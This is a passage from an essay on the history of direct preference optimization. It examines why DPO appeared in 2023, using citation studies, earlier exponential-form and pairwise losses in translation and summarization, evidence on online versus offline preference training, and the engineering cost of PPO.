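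This fits the explanation well, but one success by a mixed team is weak evidence unless we know how many other mixed teams tried. The authors' own accounts don't help much. Recall's *Stanford CS234 I Guest Lecture on DPO* (2024), a summary of a lecture by the three lead authors, says their motive was the difficulty of getting PPO to work for research problems. In Sharma's account of the discovery, no language expert supplies a missing piece.

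The derivation also requires very little knowledge of language research, only that a language model assigns a probability to a whole answer and that labelers compare answers to the same prompt. A control researcher could have learned both from Ziegler's 2019 paper in an afternoon.

### How far apart the fields were

Citations give a rough measure of the distance. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, collected about 77,000 papers on language processing from 1965 to 2022, with 3.1 million citations to other work. A classifier assigned the cited papers to 23 fields. They then calculated a diversity index,

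1 − Σ p_f²

where p_f is the share of citations that go to field f. The index is 0 if all citations go to one field and close to 1 if many fields receive equal shares. For language processing it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. The share of citations that went to other language papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020.

These numbers measure how widely language researchers cited across fields, not how close they were to control research, so they don't support the explanation. The index fell mainly because language researchers cited more computer science, whose share rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. A share of 83% alone caps the index at 1 − 0.83², or 0.31. Machine learning, which language papers cited about 2.5 times as often as linguistics, counts as computer science here, so the index could have fallen just as far if every language researcher had started reading about reinforcement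 learning.

The figures for areas within language processing are more relevant. In machine translation, 65.7% of citations go to other papers on machine translation, the highest share that Wahle and colleagues found, and summarization comes next with about half. Researchers in these two areas had developed losses very close to DPO's, as described below, and researchers in other areas could easily have missed them.

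*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares language conferences with NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that also publishes a lot of reinforcement learning. From 2022 to 2024, NeurIPS papers cited other NeurIPS papers 2.26 times as often as they would have if authors had picked papers from the study's collection at random, but they cited language papers only 0.38 times as often as random picking would predict. The collection includes no robotics conferences, so these figures don't measure how far language research was from robot control.

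Some language researchers described the distance themselves. In Latent Space's *The Origin and Future of RLHF*, Lambert quotes Meta's July 2023 Llama 2 paper, which says that reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. Lambert thinks the paper reads like the work of skeptics who were surprised by their results. Slides for a 2026 language course at Stanford say that people commonly considered reinforcement learning with language models very hard to get right.

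However, the gap was closing around the time direct preference optimization was derived. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) follows 4,181 established language researchers. Until 2020 they published nearly 80% of their papers at language conferences, but by 2025 this had fallen to 63%. The share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025, and Jurgens places the turning point between 2020 and 2022. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) maps 106,622 conference papers by the similarity of their content. The boundaries between subfields are clear for 2000–2009 and blurred for 2020–2024.

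Unlike the partition function, the obstacle in this explanation weakened shortly before DPO. But large language models probably caused much of the movement between the fields, so this explanation may rely on the same growth in the number of people interested in language models as the deflationary account.

### The exponential formula in language research

The explanation also requires that language researchers did not know the formula, but Korbak, Go and their colleagues, who worked on language models, certainly knew it by 2022. Others had published it much earlier.

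In 2010 Kuzman Ganchev and colleagues described posterior regularization, a way to give a model knowledge that its training data don't supply. When a program matches the words of a sentence with those of its translation, for example, each word should usually have at most one partner. They start from a model p and look for the distribution q that is closest to it in KL divergence while keeping the average number of violations, φ, below a limit. The solution is

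q(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(−λ · φ(x,y)) / Z(x)

where λ is as large as it needs to be to meet the limit. This is RLHF's closed-form optimum, with p as the reference policy and −λφ in place of r/β.

Suppose answer A has a reference probability of 0.5 and breaks a rule that the model may break at most 25% of the time. The closest permitted distribution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, and λ is ln 3. Anyone who knew only the two distributions could recover the penalty for A from their log-ratios, because log(0.25/0.5) − log(0.45/0.3) = −ln 3. DPO calculates its implicit reward the same way. Ganchev and colleagues did not need this calculation because they had written the rules themselves. Their models also had a simple enough structure for them to compute Z exactly.

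Mohammad Norouzi and colleagues at Google applied the exponential form to neural networks in 2016, for translation and speech recognition. Their method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood, addresses the problem that ordinary training treats every output except the correct one as equally wrong. They spread the probability over many outputs according to how similar each is to the correct one, y*:

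q(y|y*) = exp(r(y,y*)/τ) / Z(y*)

They then train the network to imitate samples from q. The formula has no reference policy, which amounts to using one that gives every output the same probability. In the three-answer example, with τ = 1, the target probabilities for A, B and C are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The logarithms of the probabilities for C and A differ by ln 4, which is exactly the difference in reward. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model would have given

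L = −log σ( τ log π(y_w|x) − τ log π(y_l|x) )

or DPO without a reference policy. Norouzi and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied outputs minimizes KL(π‖q), which is essentially the second step of the DPO derivation. But their reward was a formula for counting errors, so they had nothing to infer from human choices.

Zhiting Hu and colleagues came closer in 2018. They pointed out that posterior regularization and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same mathematical form, so a constraint can be treated as a reward. They then went a step further and learned the constraint from data, borrowing a technique from inverse reinforcement learning. If f is the learned constraint and α its weight, their target is

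q(y) = p(y) · exp(α f(y)) / Z

"Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints" (2018) used the exponential formula, a reference model and a reward learned by a network. It tested the method on one language task, generating sentences that fit a template, and one image task, generating pictures of people in specified poses.

However, Hu and colleagues learned f from examples of good outputs. With such data, DPO's substitution gives only ordinary imitation, so they would have gained nothing by trying it.

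### Pairwise losses in translation and summarization

Language researchers also had losses that compare two texts, such as the one Mark Hopkins and Jonathan May published in *Tuning as Ranking* in 2011. Translation systems of the time scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum, w · h(x,y), of features such as how fluent the text was and how well its phrases matched the original. Good weights were hard to find when there were many features.

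Hopkins and May turned the problem into classification. For each sentence they sampled 5,000 pairs of candidate translations and kept the 50 pairs that differed most in BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation. They then trained a standard classifier to predict the better translation in each pair. With logistic regression, the loss is

L = −log σ( w · h(x,y_w) − w · h(x,y_l) )

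Researchers often treated such a score as a log-probability that still needed normalizing, with π(y|x) = exp(w · h(x,y)) / Z(x). Since both translations are of the same sentence, log Z(x) cancels, and the loss becomes

L = −log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) )

This is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every translation the same probability.

The resemblance is even closer if we restore a real reference policy. Suppose the features adjust an existing model, so that π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(w · h(x,y)/β) / Z(x). The implicit reward is then w · h(x,y) − β log Z(x). The second term cancels when we compare two responses to the same x, so the DPO loss for this policy is exactly the loss that Hopkins and May minimized in 2011.

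The same weights w define both the reward and the policy, so nobody had to derive the connection between them. A developer who fitted a reward model to the pairs would have found the optimal policy at the same time. The connection is harder to see in a modern language model, which computes the probability of each token and has no separate score for the whole answer. Translation researchers also had little reason to think of the policy as a distribution, since their systems output the translation with the highest score.

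BRIO, a summarization method from 2022, works with neural networks. It is the method from which RRHF's ranking loss comes. Yixin Liu and colleagues had a model write 16 candidate summaries of an article and ranked them by ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. The model's score for a summary is its log-probability, adjusted for length:

s(y) = log π(y|x) / |y|^α

For a summary i that ranks above a summary j, the loss is

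L = max(0, s(y_j) − s(y_i) + (j − i)λ)

The loss requires the better of two summaries to score higher by a margin that grows with the difference between their ranks. Adding an ordinary imitation loss preserves the model's ability to write.

Turning BRIO into DPO would mean replacing s(y) with β log(π/π_ref), the max function with −log σ, and the automatic ranking with human choices. Only the change of score requires the derivation. Liu and colleagues had even described their network as having two roles, generating summaries and evaluating them.

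The DPO paper's 51 references include none of the five works by Ganchev, Norouzi, Hu, Hopkins and Liu. This suggests that DPO did not come from combining control theory with the closest work in language research, though the Stanford researchers may have known of those works without citing them. They seem to have derived a loss very similar to that of Hopkins and May in a different way.

### People who knew both fields

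Combinations of control and language research were also older than DPO. The 2017 paper by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on melodies has "KL-control" in its title, a term from control theory. Among its authors were Dzmitry Bahdanau, who had helped invent the attention mechanism for machine translation, and Shixiang Gu, who worked on reinforcement learning for robots. One version of their algorithm chooses the next note with the policy

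π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) · exp(G(s,a))

where p is the original network and G is a learned value. If a single decision ends the task, G is the reward divided by the penalty's weight, so this is again the closed-form optimum. In 2020 Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on a fixed set of human conversations, also with KL control. Rafailov and colleagues cite both papers for the RLHF objective. But Jaques and colleagues took their rewards from music theory in one case and from signs of users' satisfaction, such as the sentiment of their messages, in the other. Neither paper uses comparisons.

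| Work | What serves as the reward | Source of comparisons | Has a reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganchev and colleagues, 2010 | rules written by hand | none | yes |
| Hopkins and May, 2011 | weighted features | BLEU | no |
| Norouzi and colleagues, 2016 | similarity to the correct output | none | no |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | rules of music theory | none | yes |
| Hu and colleagues, 2018 | a learned constraint | none | yes |
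| Liu and colleagues (BRIO), 2022 | adjusted log-probability | ROUGE | no |
| DPO, 2023 | log-ratio to the reference policy | people | yes |

Before DPO, no work in the table uses both comparisons and a reference policy. Within language research, some works use comparisons and others use a reference policy, so a gap between language and control researchers cannot explain why the two were not combined. A more likely reason is that people who used comparisons wanted a good ranking, which doesn't require a reference policy, while people with a reference policy already had a reward or examples.

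Language researchers had tried reinforcement learning with human feedback, too. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues improved a translation system with a reward model fitted to people's ratings of 800 translations. They also collected comparisons, but found the ratings easier to learn from.

Some people published the exponential formula in both fields. Norouzi and Dale Schuurmans published reward-augmented maximum likelihood and, within about a year, path consistency learning, the control method that learns the normalizing term with a network. Neither project had human comparisons.

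OpenAI had the comparisons, and its 2019 team already included both control and language researchers. Ziegler's paper had eight authors, including Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons. Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Amodei, also among the eight, had co-written the GPT-2 paper. If distance between the two fields delayed DPO, such a team should have had a good chance of finding it, and this one had more than three years to do so.

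John Schulman is the hardest case for the explanation. He was the lead author of the PPO paper, and in April 2017 he, Xi Chen and Pieter Abbeel proved that two families of reinforcement learning algorithms make equivalent updates when there is a KL penalty. They used the equation

Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) )

where τ is the weight of the penalty. For a single answer this is DPO's reparameterization, just as in path consistency learning. Five years later Schulman was a coauthor of the InstructGPT paper, which uses the Bradley–Terry loss, so he had worked with both of the equations that DPO combines. In 2017 he and his coauthors were comparing algorithms on Atari games, where the reward is the score, and nobody seems to have recorded whether he ever thought of using the equation on human comparisons.

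In a weaker version of the explanation, both fields knew the parts, but hardly anyone who knew them all was also working on RLHF. This version fits most of these cases. Norouzi, Hu and Jaques fit it because they lacked either the comparisons or a reason to remove a reward model. It also helps explain why developers outside the large companies did not find the loss in 2021 or 2022, when language researchers were only beginning to publish in the same places as reinforcement learning researchers.

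Distance between the two fields doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't derive DPO, since people there with all the relevant knowledge were working on RLHF. The history of the Stanford team also counts against this explanation. Mitchell, Finn and Manning published a paper together on editing language models in October 2021, four months after Ermon's group had published IQ-Learn. The team thus had the necessary mix of backgrounds about a year and a half before deriving DPO, but had apparently not yet taken up RLHF. The team's move to RLHF explains the date better than any increase in contact between the two fields.

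## Whether researchers were right to think fresh samples were needed

DPO trains a policy using the probabilities it assigns to answers already in a fixed dataset, without generating new ones. Before 2023, nearly everyone who did RLHF had the policy generate new answers throughout training, and several of them published reasons for doing so. DPO may therefore have come late because researchers believed that a policy has to learn from its own latest answers, which would have made a loss for a fixed dataset seem hardly worth looking for.

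### What people believed before May 2023

PPO trains on fresh samples, which are answers generated by the current policy. Developers can also ask people to choose between some of those answers, then retrain the reward model on these fresh labels. DPO in its original form uses neither, but most of the arguments for fresh data published before 2023 were about labels.

Ziegler and colleagues gave the basic reason for collecting fresh samples in 2019. They first trained their reward model on answers from the original language model. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. They therefore kept collecting comparisons during training and retrained the reward model 19 times per run, pausing whenever the labelers fell behind.

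They also trained models with labels only for the original model's answers. When both models had 60,000 labels for summaries, the one with fresh labels won 64% of the comparisons for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) Fresh labels made no difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. The summary results are noisy, since on Reddit posts a model with 60,000 labels lost 60% of its comparisons with one that had 30,000. The experiment also doesn't show whether DPO would have worked, because PPO used two million new answers per run with either set of labels.

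Fresh labels were a nuisance to collect. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole system, and by the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. They recommended collecting labels in batches between training runs.

Stiennon and colleagues did this the following year, but they kept PPO. They also measured the effect of optimizing a policy too far against a fixed reward model. As they weakened the KL penalty, people at first liked the summaries more and then less. Eventually, people were less likely to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored higher.

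Anthropic's researchers went back to collecting new labels frequently. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores were similar for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. The researchers suspected that the reward models had been trained on too few very good answers, so they had crowdworkers chat with the latest policies and compare two replies at each turn. About once a week, they added the new comparisons to the dataset and retrained the reward models and policies.

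To check that fresh labels caused the improvement, they trained two 52-billion-parameter models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons all came from early models. The second's came in equal parts from early models, from answers a reward model had picked as good, and from recent RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence for fresh labels, but PPO again produced fresh samples in both runs.

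John Schulman, lead author on the PPO paper, made a similar case in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL. He said that training pushes a policy toward the reward model's errors, which is a worse problem than unfamiliar answers alone, so his team collects new comparisons and refits the reward model. But he also called RLHF a kind of offline reinforcement learning, because the dataset is fixed between those rounds. When the host asked about methods that turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning, Schulman replied that they sometimes do better and sometimes worse, and that they had done worse on the problems his team tried. His reply is the closest thing to direct evidence for the explanation, since it comes from an OpenAI researcher who had tried simpler alternatives to reinforcement learning.

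In spring 2023 Schulman gave a talk called "RL and Truthfulness - Towards TruthGPT", which the news site The Decoder reported. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) restated its argument in a post that April. If a model trained to imitate a correct answer it doesn't know learns anything general, it learns to make things up. A model that writes its own answers gets low scores for invented ones and can learn to rely on what it knows. Goldberg concluded that knowledge questions require reinforcement learning.

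The argument works against imitation but not against DPO. If labelers prefer "I don't know" to a wrong guess, the DPO loss lowers the probability of the guess. The answers being compared should come from a model that knows roughly what the trained model knows, but it needn't be the trained model's latest version. A reader could easily have missed this distinction in April 2023, when imitation was the usual alternative to reinforcement learning.

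### The comparison in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues ran the first test of DPO against PPO, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their film review experiment included 22 runs across several methods, with four settings of PPO's target KL divergence and four values of β for DPO. DPO outperformed even a version of PPO that trained on the true reward.

That last result is suspicious because both methods have the same objective, and no policy can score above the objective's optimum. If PPO had come close to the optimum with the true reward, DPO could at best have tied with it, so PPO must have stopped well short. Ziegler and colleagues had already found in 2019 that PPO's policies were still significantly below the best possible reward after two million samples, and that longer training closed most of the gap.

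The data also suited DPO unusually well. The reference policy generated four completions for each of 25,000 openings, and a classifier ranked them, giving 150,000 comparisons of the same sort of text that the policy would later generate.

On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Each figure is for that method's best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At high temperatures PPO did no better than the untrained model. Human judges comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues also tested both models on news articles, which neither had trained on, and DPO's win rate was 36% against PPO's 26%.

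The dialogue experiment has no real PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO model from a well-known source, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter model. As a rough substitute, they sampled 128 answers to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well.

Together, the experiments show that DPO matched or beat the PPO that an academic group could run in spring 2023. That was enough to make DPO useful, but the experiments did not show whether fresh samples help when the developer uses PPO well.

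### Later comparisons

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, looked for the settings PPO needs to work well. The most important were large batches, rescaling the estimates of how much better an answer is than expected, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. With these, PPO beat DPO in every test, from dialogue to programming. On a set of competition problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% when it could submit ten of 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a specialized 41-billion-parameter system.

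Hamish Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO outperformed DPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), but by smaller margins of up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, so the choice of data mattered more than the algorithm.

PPO and DPO differ in much more than sampling, so these results can't show that fresh samples made the difference. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of fresh samples in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) by training policies online and offline with the same loss. They used the loss from IPO, the DPO variant that aims for a fixed gap between two answers. The offline policies were trained on answers from a fixed dataset. In online training, the current policy wrote the answers and a preference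 model fitted to that same dataset picked the winners, so the online policies had fresh samples but no fresh human labels.

On all four datasets, covering summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness, online training gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the starting model and reached a higher peak quality. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tuned the settings for offline training but used one fixed setting for online training, so the comparison if anything favored offline training. They scored the answers with a separate "golden" preference model, so the results measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

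They then tested five explanations for the gap. Neither the variety nor the quality of the answers in the dataset accounted for it convincingly. The gap persisted with a different type of loss and with larger policies. Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying which of two answers people preferred, yet they produced worse answers. Building the fixed dataset from answers close to those of the starting policy did help.

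Fahim Tajwar and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). They found that fresh samples help most when good answers are unlikely under the reference policy, and that lowering the probability of bad answers helps too. Rafailov and three of his DPO co-authors also co-wrote this paper.

### Why the same comparisons lead to different policies

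These results are puzzling at first because DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, and a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

Xu and colleagues offer a proof that every policy PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimizes it. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. In the only comparison in the data, the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero, so a policy can minimize it while giving the third answer 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

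This counterexample works only if the third answer's reference probability is exactly zero, which the theorem in the DPO paper rules out. If that probability were small but positive, a reward model fitted to the single comparison could give the third answer a very high reward, and PPO would then favor it too.

The more practical difference is that PPO calculates the KL penalty on answers the policy generates, while the DPO loss includes only answers in the data. PPO's penalty therefore grows when the policy drifts toward an answer missing from the data. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

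A network's limited flexibility makes poor coverage worse, as Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2025 with their one-weight policy. The example with answers A, B and C can put numbers on this. Suppose the network has a single weight w, which multiplies B's probability by e^w and C's by e^(−w), after which the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Of every 20 comparisons, 19 are between A and B and one is between A and C. With β = 1, the methods end up here:

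| Training | A | B | C | Average reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| DPO on these comparisons | 0.434 | 0.470 | 0.096 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| DPO on pairs from the reference policy | 0.505 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.515 | 0.505 |
| DPO on pairs from the current policy | 0.500 | 0.199 | 0.301 | 0.555 | 0.514 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 0.494 | 0.179 | 0.327 | 0.577 | 0.515 |

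People prefer B to A two times in three, so DPO raises w to fit the 19 comparisons. This lowers the probability of C, the best answer, and leaves the policy worse than the untrained one. Given enough comparisons, a reward model with a separate number for each answer learns all three rewards from the same lopsided data, and reinforcement learning then lowers w.

DPO moves w in the right direction when the pairs come from the reference policy. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding about data close to the starting policy. DPO gets almost to the RLHF optimum when the pairs come from the current policy, because the loss then depends mostly on the answers that policy gives.

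In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Gokul Swamy and colleagues ask why a separate reward model should help with real language models, given that sampling can't create new information about preferences. They find most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward model can be learned well from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas DPO has to search all policies with the same data.

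Zhang (2026) reports similar evidence in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, a study from September 2026. Zhang ran controlled experiments on why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round, and identified the separate preference model used in those rounds as a key factor. The paper's offline method therefore fits a preference model first, then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities instead of on people's yes-or-no choices. If Zhang is right about the preference model, some of the advantage people attributed to fresh samples came from that model.

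### When fresh samples help

Other comparisons from 2026 suggest that the benefit depends on who or what judges the new answers. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies DPO to models that predict the shapes of proteins, where developers can score only a limited number of predictions. It uses the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match. With 100 scored predictions, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many predictions were scored. These figures are averages over five runs on one protein. Each new sample brought a new score from outside the model, which gave online training information that Tang and colleagues' online policies lacked.

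*CroCo* (2026), which trains models across languages on their own answers, reports the opposite. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline within 200 steps and kept it, whereas online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the biases of a reward model trained by others. With offline DPO, the reward model labels the answers once, before training, so the policy can't adapt its answers to the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues had described the danger of such exploitation in 2020.

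Fresh samples help when the judge is accurate on them but can do harm when it isn't. The need for an accurate judge also supports the old argument for fresh labels, that they keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that RLHF improves more when developers collect comparisons from an updated policy more often, although training new models from scratch each time soon becomes too expensive.

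### Whether a correct belief delayed DPO

Researchers from 2019 to 2022 were largely right to think fresh samples were needed. Someone at OpenAI or Anthropic who had labelers available could reasonably expect an offline loss to give a somewhat worse model.

Researchers could be right that fresh samples were better and still be slow to discover a useful offline method. Such a method is particularly useful to people who can't afford online reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on the reinforcement learning for one 6.7-billion-parameter model. Developers still choose offline DPO to save money. For example, *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents on about 21,000 fixed comparisons to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. If researchers at the large companies asked only which method gave the best model, they had little reason to look for one that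 was nearly as good and much cheaper.

But the belief that fresh samples were needed was no reason to avoid the DPO loss, which works on new answers as well as old ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an online version in which, at each step, the current policy generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss is applied to the best and the worst. This needs a reward model but no critic.

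Fresh labels are even easier to combine with DPO. Anthropic's weekly procedure in 2022 was to add new comparisons to the old ones, fit new reward models and train new policies. The dataset was fixed within each week, so DPO could have replaced the last two steps. DPO could also have been used on the batches that Ziegler and colleagues recommended in 2019. A researcher who held every documented belief about fresh labels could therefore still have found DPO useful.

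The belief that fresh samples were needed could have held researchers back only if they treated two separate choices as one: where the comparisons come from, and which loss trains the policy on them. Some evidence suggests that people did this even after DPO existed. A year after the DPO paper, *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to repeated rounds of DPO with new data, described this approach as largely unexplored compared with offline DPO.

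The belief explains the date poorly, because it was still strong in April 2023, when Goldberg wrote that reinforcement learning was necessary, and the best evidence for it came later. It better explains who found the loss. Rafailov and Finn had published work on offline reinforcement learning for robots in 2020, and the DPO paper treats a fixed set of comparisons as the normal case. It also notes that developers would like to reuse public preference datasets rather than collect their own. The Stanford group took its human comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it never planned to collect fresh labels.

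## Whether investment in PPO discouraged the search

Another explanation for the delay is that OpenAI and Anthropic's investment in PPO kept them from looking for anything simpler. By 2022 they had spent years getting PPO to work on language models, and they had working code, computers set up for it and people who could tell why a run was failing.

### What "sunk investment" could mean

People who give this explanation may mean that developers were biased and kept PPO because they had already invested in it. They may also mean that keeping PPO was sensible, since working code and experienced staff meant the next run took little extra work. Or they may mean that developers with no PPO code of their own adopted it because OpenAI had published good models trained that way.

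A hypothetical example shows the difference between bias and a sensible saving. Suppose a laboratory has spent $2 million on its PPO system and pays $100,000 for each model it trains. A simpler method would cost $300,000 to develop and $40,000 per model, so it would pay for itself after five models. The $2 million is gone either way and should not affect the decision. A laboratory that plans to train three models saves money by keeping PPO, but one that plans to train twenty and keeps PPO because of the $2 million is making a mistake.

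If developers kept using PPO out of bias, those who had invested the most in it should have been the slowest to leave once something better existed. If they kept it to save money, they should have left as soon as the new method was clearly worth the change. If they were imitating others, newcomers with nothing invested in PPO should have chosen it too, then dropped it when a well-known model was trained with something else.

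### What it takes to run PPO on a language model

PPO keeps four networks in memory and trains two of them, the policy and the critic. With the usual optimizer, a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, and a frozen one about 2. If each network has 6.7 billion parameters, the four need about 241 gigabytes before any text is processed, which is more than three of the largest A100 GPUs can hold. DPO needs about 121 gigabytes for the policy and the reference policy. A developer can compute the reference probabilities in advance, which leaves only the policy in memory.

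PPO also has to generate text during training. In *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023), Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues at Microsoft report that generating answers accounts for about 20% of the computation in their setup but can take up much of the time, because the model has to run once for each of the 256 tokens in an answer. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs in 13.6 hours, of which PPO took 10.8, supervised fine-tuning 2.5 and the reward model a quarter of an hour. PPO took this long even with a small reward model of 350 million parameters and software built for speed. They write that earlier systems often used less than 5% of the hardware's capacity.

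PPO also involves implementation details that papers leave out. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 from a reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work. One concerns dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout gives the same text a different probability each time, which makes the KL penalty unreliable and distorts the ratio of new to old probabilities that PPO clips. Another concerns the reward model, which outputs a score at every token although only the score at the end-of-text token counts. In one example that score is 0.65, while scores at earlier tokens fall as low as −7.04, so a program that reads the wrong position trains on a meaningless reward.

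Some of their details matter for DPO too. For instance, if a developer uses the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill empty space, the model may never learn to stop writing. Still, Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results improved with model size, and it came out three and a half years after OpenAI's work.

In an interview with Interconnects, Louis Castricato described scaling PPO at Carper AI for models of 70 to 100 billion parameters. His team had to train the critic separately before the policy could start learning. The program that generated answers stored the model differently from the program that trained it, so the team needed a fast way to move constantly changing weights between them. He doesn't think they ever found a good one. At one point, about 80% of the processing time went to the CPUs that coordinated the GPUs.

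His main advice is to stop bad runs early. He says a developer can usually tell within three or four training steps whether a run will fail, and so might launch 300 runs and stop 99% of them. He suspects that OpenAI's advantage lay largely in doing this well, though he was guessing from outside the company. If he is right, much of the investment went into learning which runs to stop, which would have been of little use with another method.

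### Who copied whom

The first widely used public library for this work was TRL, short for Transformer Reinforcement Learning. Hugging Face's announcement *TRL v1.0* (March 31, 2026) puts the first commit more than six years earlier, so Leandro von Werra started the library within about half a year of Ziegler's paper. PyPI's *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)* describes an early release that worked only with GPT-2 and offered only PPO, in an implementation that "largely follows the structure" of Ziegler and colleagues.

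When Castricato tried PPO in 2021, he found that the TRL library was buggy and had been abandoned. He and Alex Havrilla copied its code to add support for larger models, then eventually rewrote it as trlX, which was public by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Microsoft released the DeepSpeed-Chat code in April 2023, a month and a half before the DPO paper.

None of these developers had an old PPO system to protect. Microsoft's team is the clearest case of imitation, since Yao and colleagues aimed for a "one-to-one correspondence" with the three stages of InstructGPT. They also included two optional features that other projects often left out: averaging the model's weights over the course of training and mixing in ordinary next-word prediction.

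Copying this closely was reasonable. In early 2023 InstructGPT and ChatGPT were the best evidence that any recipe worked. A developer who follows a proven recipe exactly and gets a bad model knows there is a mistake somewhere, but one who changed the algorithm can't tell whether the change or a mistake caused the problem.

Castricato said that everyone had been "drinking the John Schulman Gatorade", and that OpenAI and Anthropic were committed to PPO because it had worked so well for robots and games. Lambert replied that PPO can work very well on text but is really hard, and Castricato agreed.

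Not every lab used PPO, however. DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow in 2022 with A2C, an older and simpler algorithm. CarperAI's library has always supported alternatives too, and its code page, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, lists both PPO and the offline method ILQL. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) report that offline training performed competitively and was easier to implement and scale. The team with perhaps the largest public investment in PPO was thus already promoting a way to avoid it, which is hard to reconcile with a bias toward PPO.

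### Whether anyone needed PPO's complexity

The best-known public comparison of PPO with simpler algorithms, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues), appeared only in February 2024. It examined PPO component by component. If developers had kept PPO after making a careful comparison of their own, their choice would need little explanation.

"Back to Basics: Revisiting REINFORCE Style Optimization for Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs" (2024) argues that PPO was designed for networks that learn from scratch, where one bad update can ruin the policy. A language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning already gives sensible answers and changes slowly. In the paper's experiments, PPO's clipping, which exists to prevent large updates, took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the results.

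They then tried REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole answer as one action and moves the weights in the direction

( R(x,y) − b ) · ∇ log π(y|x), where R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

R is the reward minus the KL penalty, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Answers with R above b become more likely, and the rest less likely. PPO instead estimates how well each partial answer is going, which is why it needs a critic.

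A variant from 2019, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), works without a critic. It samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. Suppose an untrained policy gives the answers A, A, B and C from the earlier example, with rewards 0, 0, 0.693 and 1.386. For C, the other three average 0.231, so its update has a weight of 1.155. The weight is 0.231 for B and −0.693 for each A.

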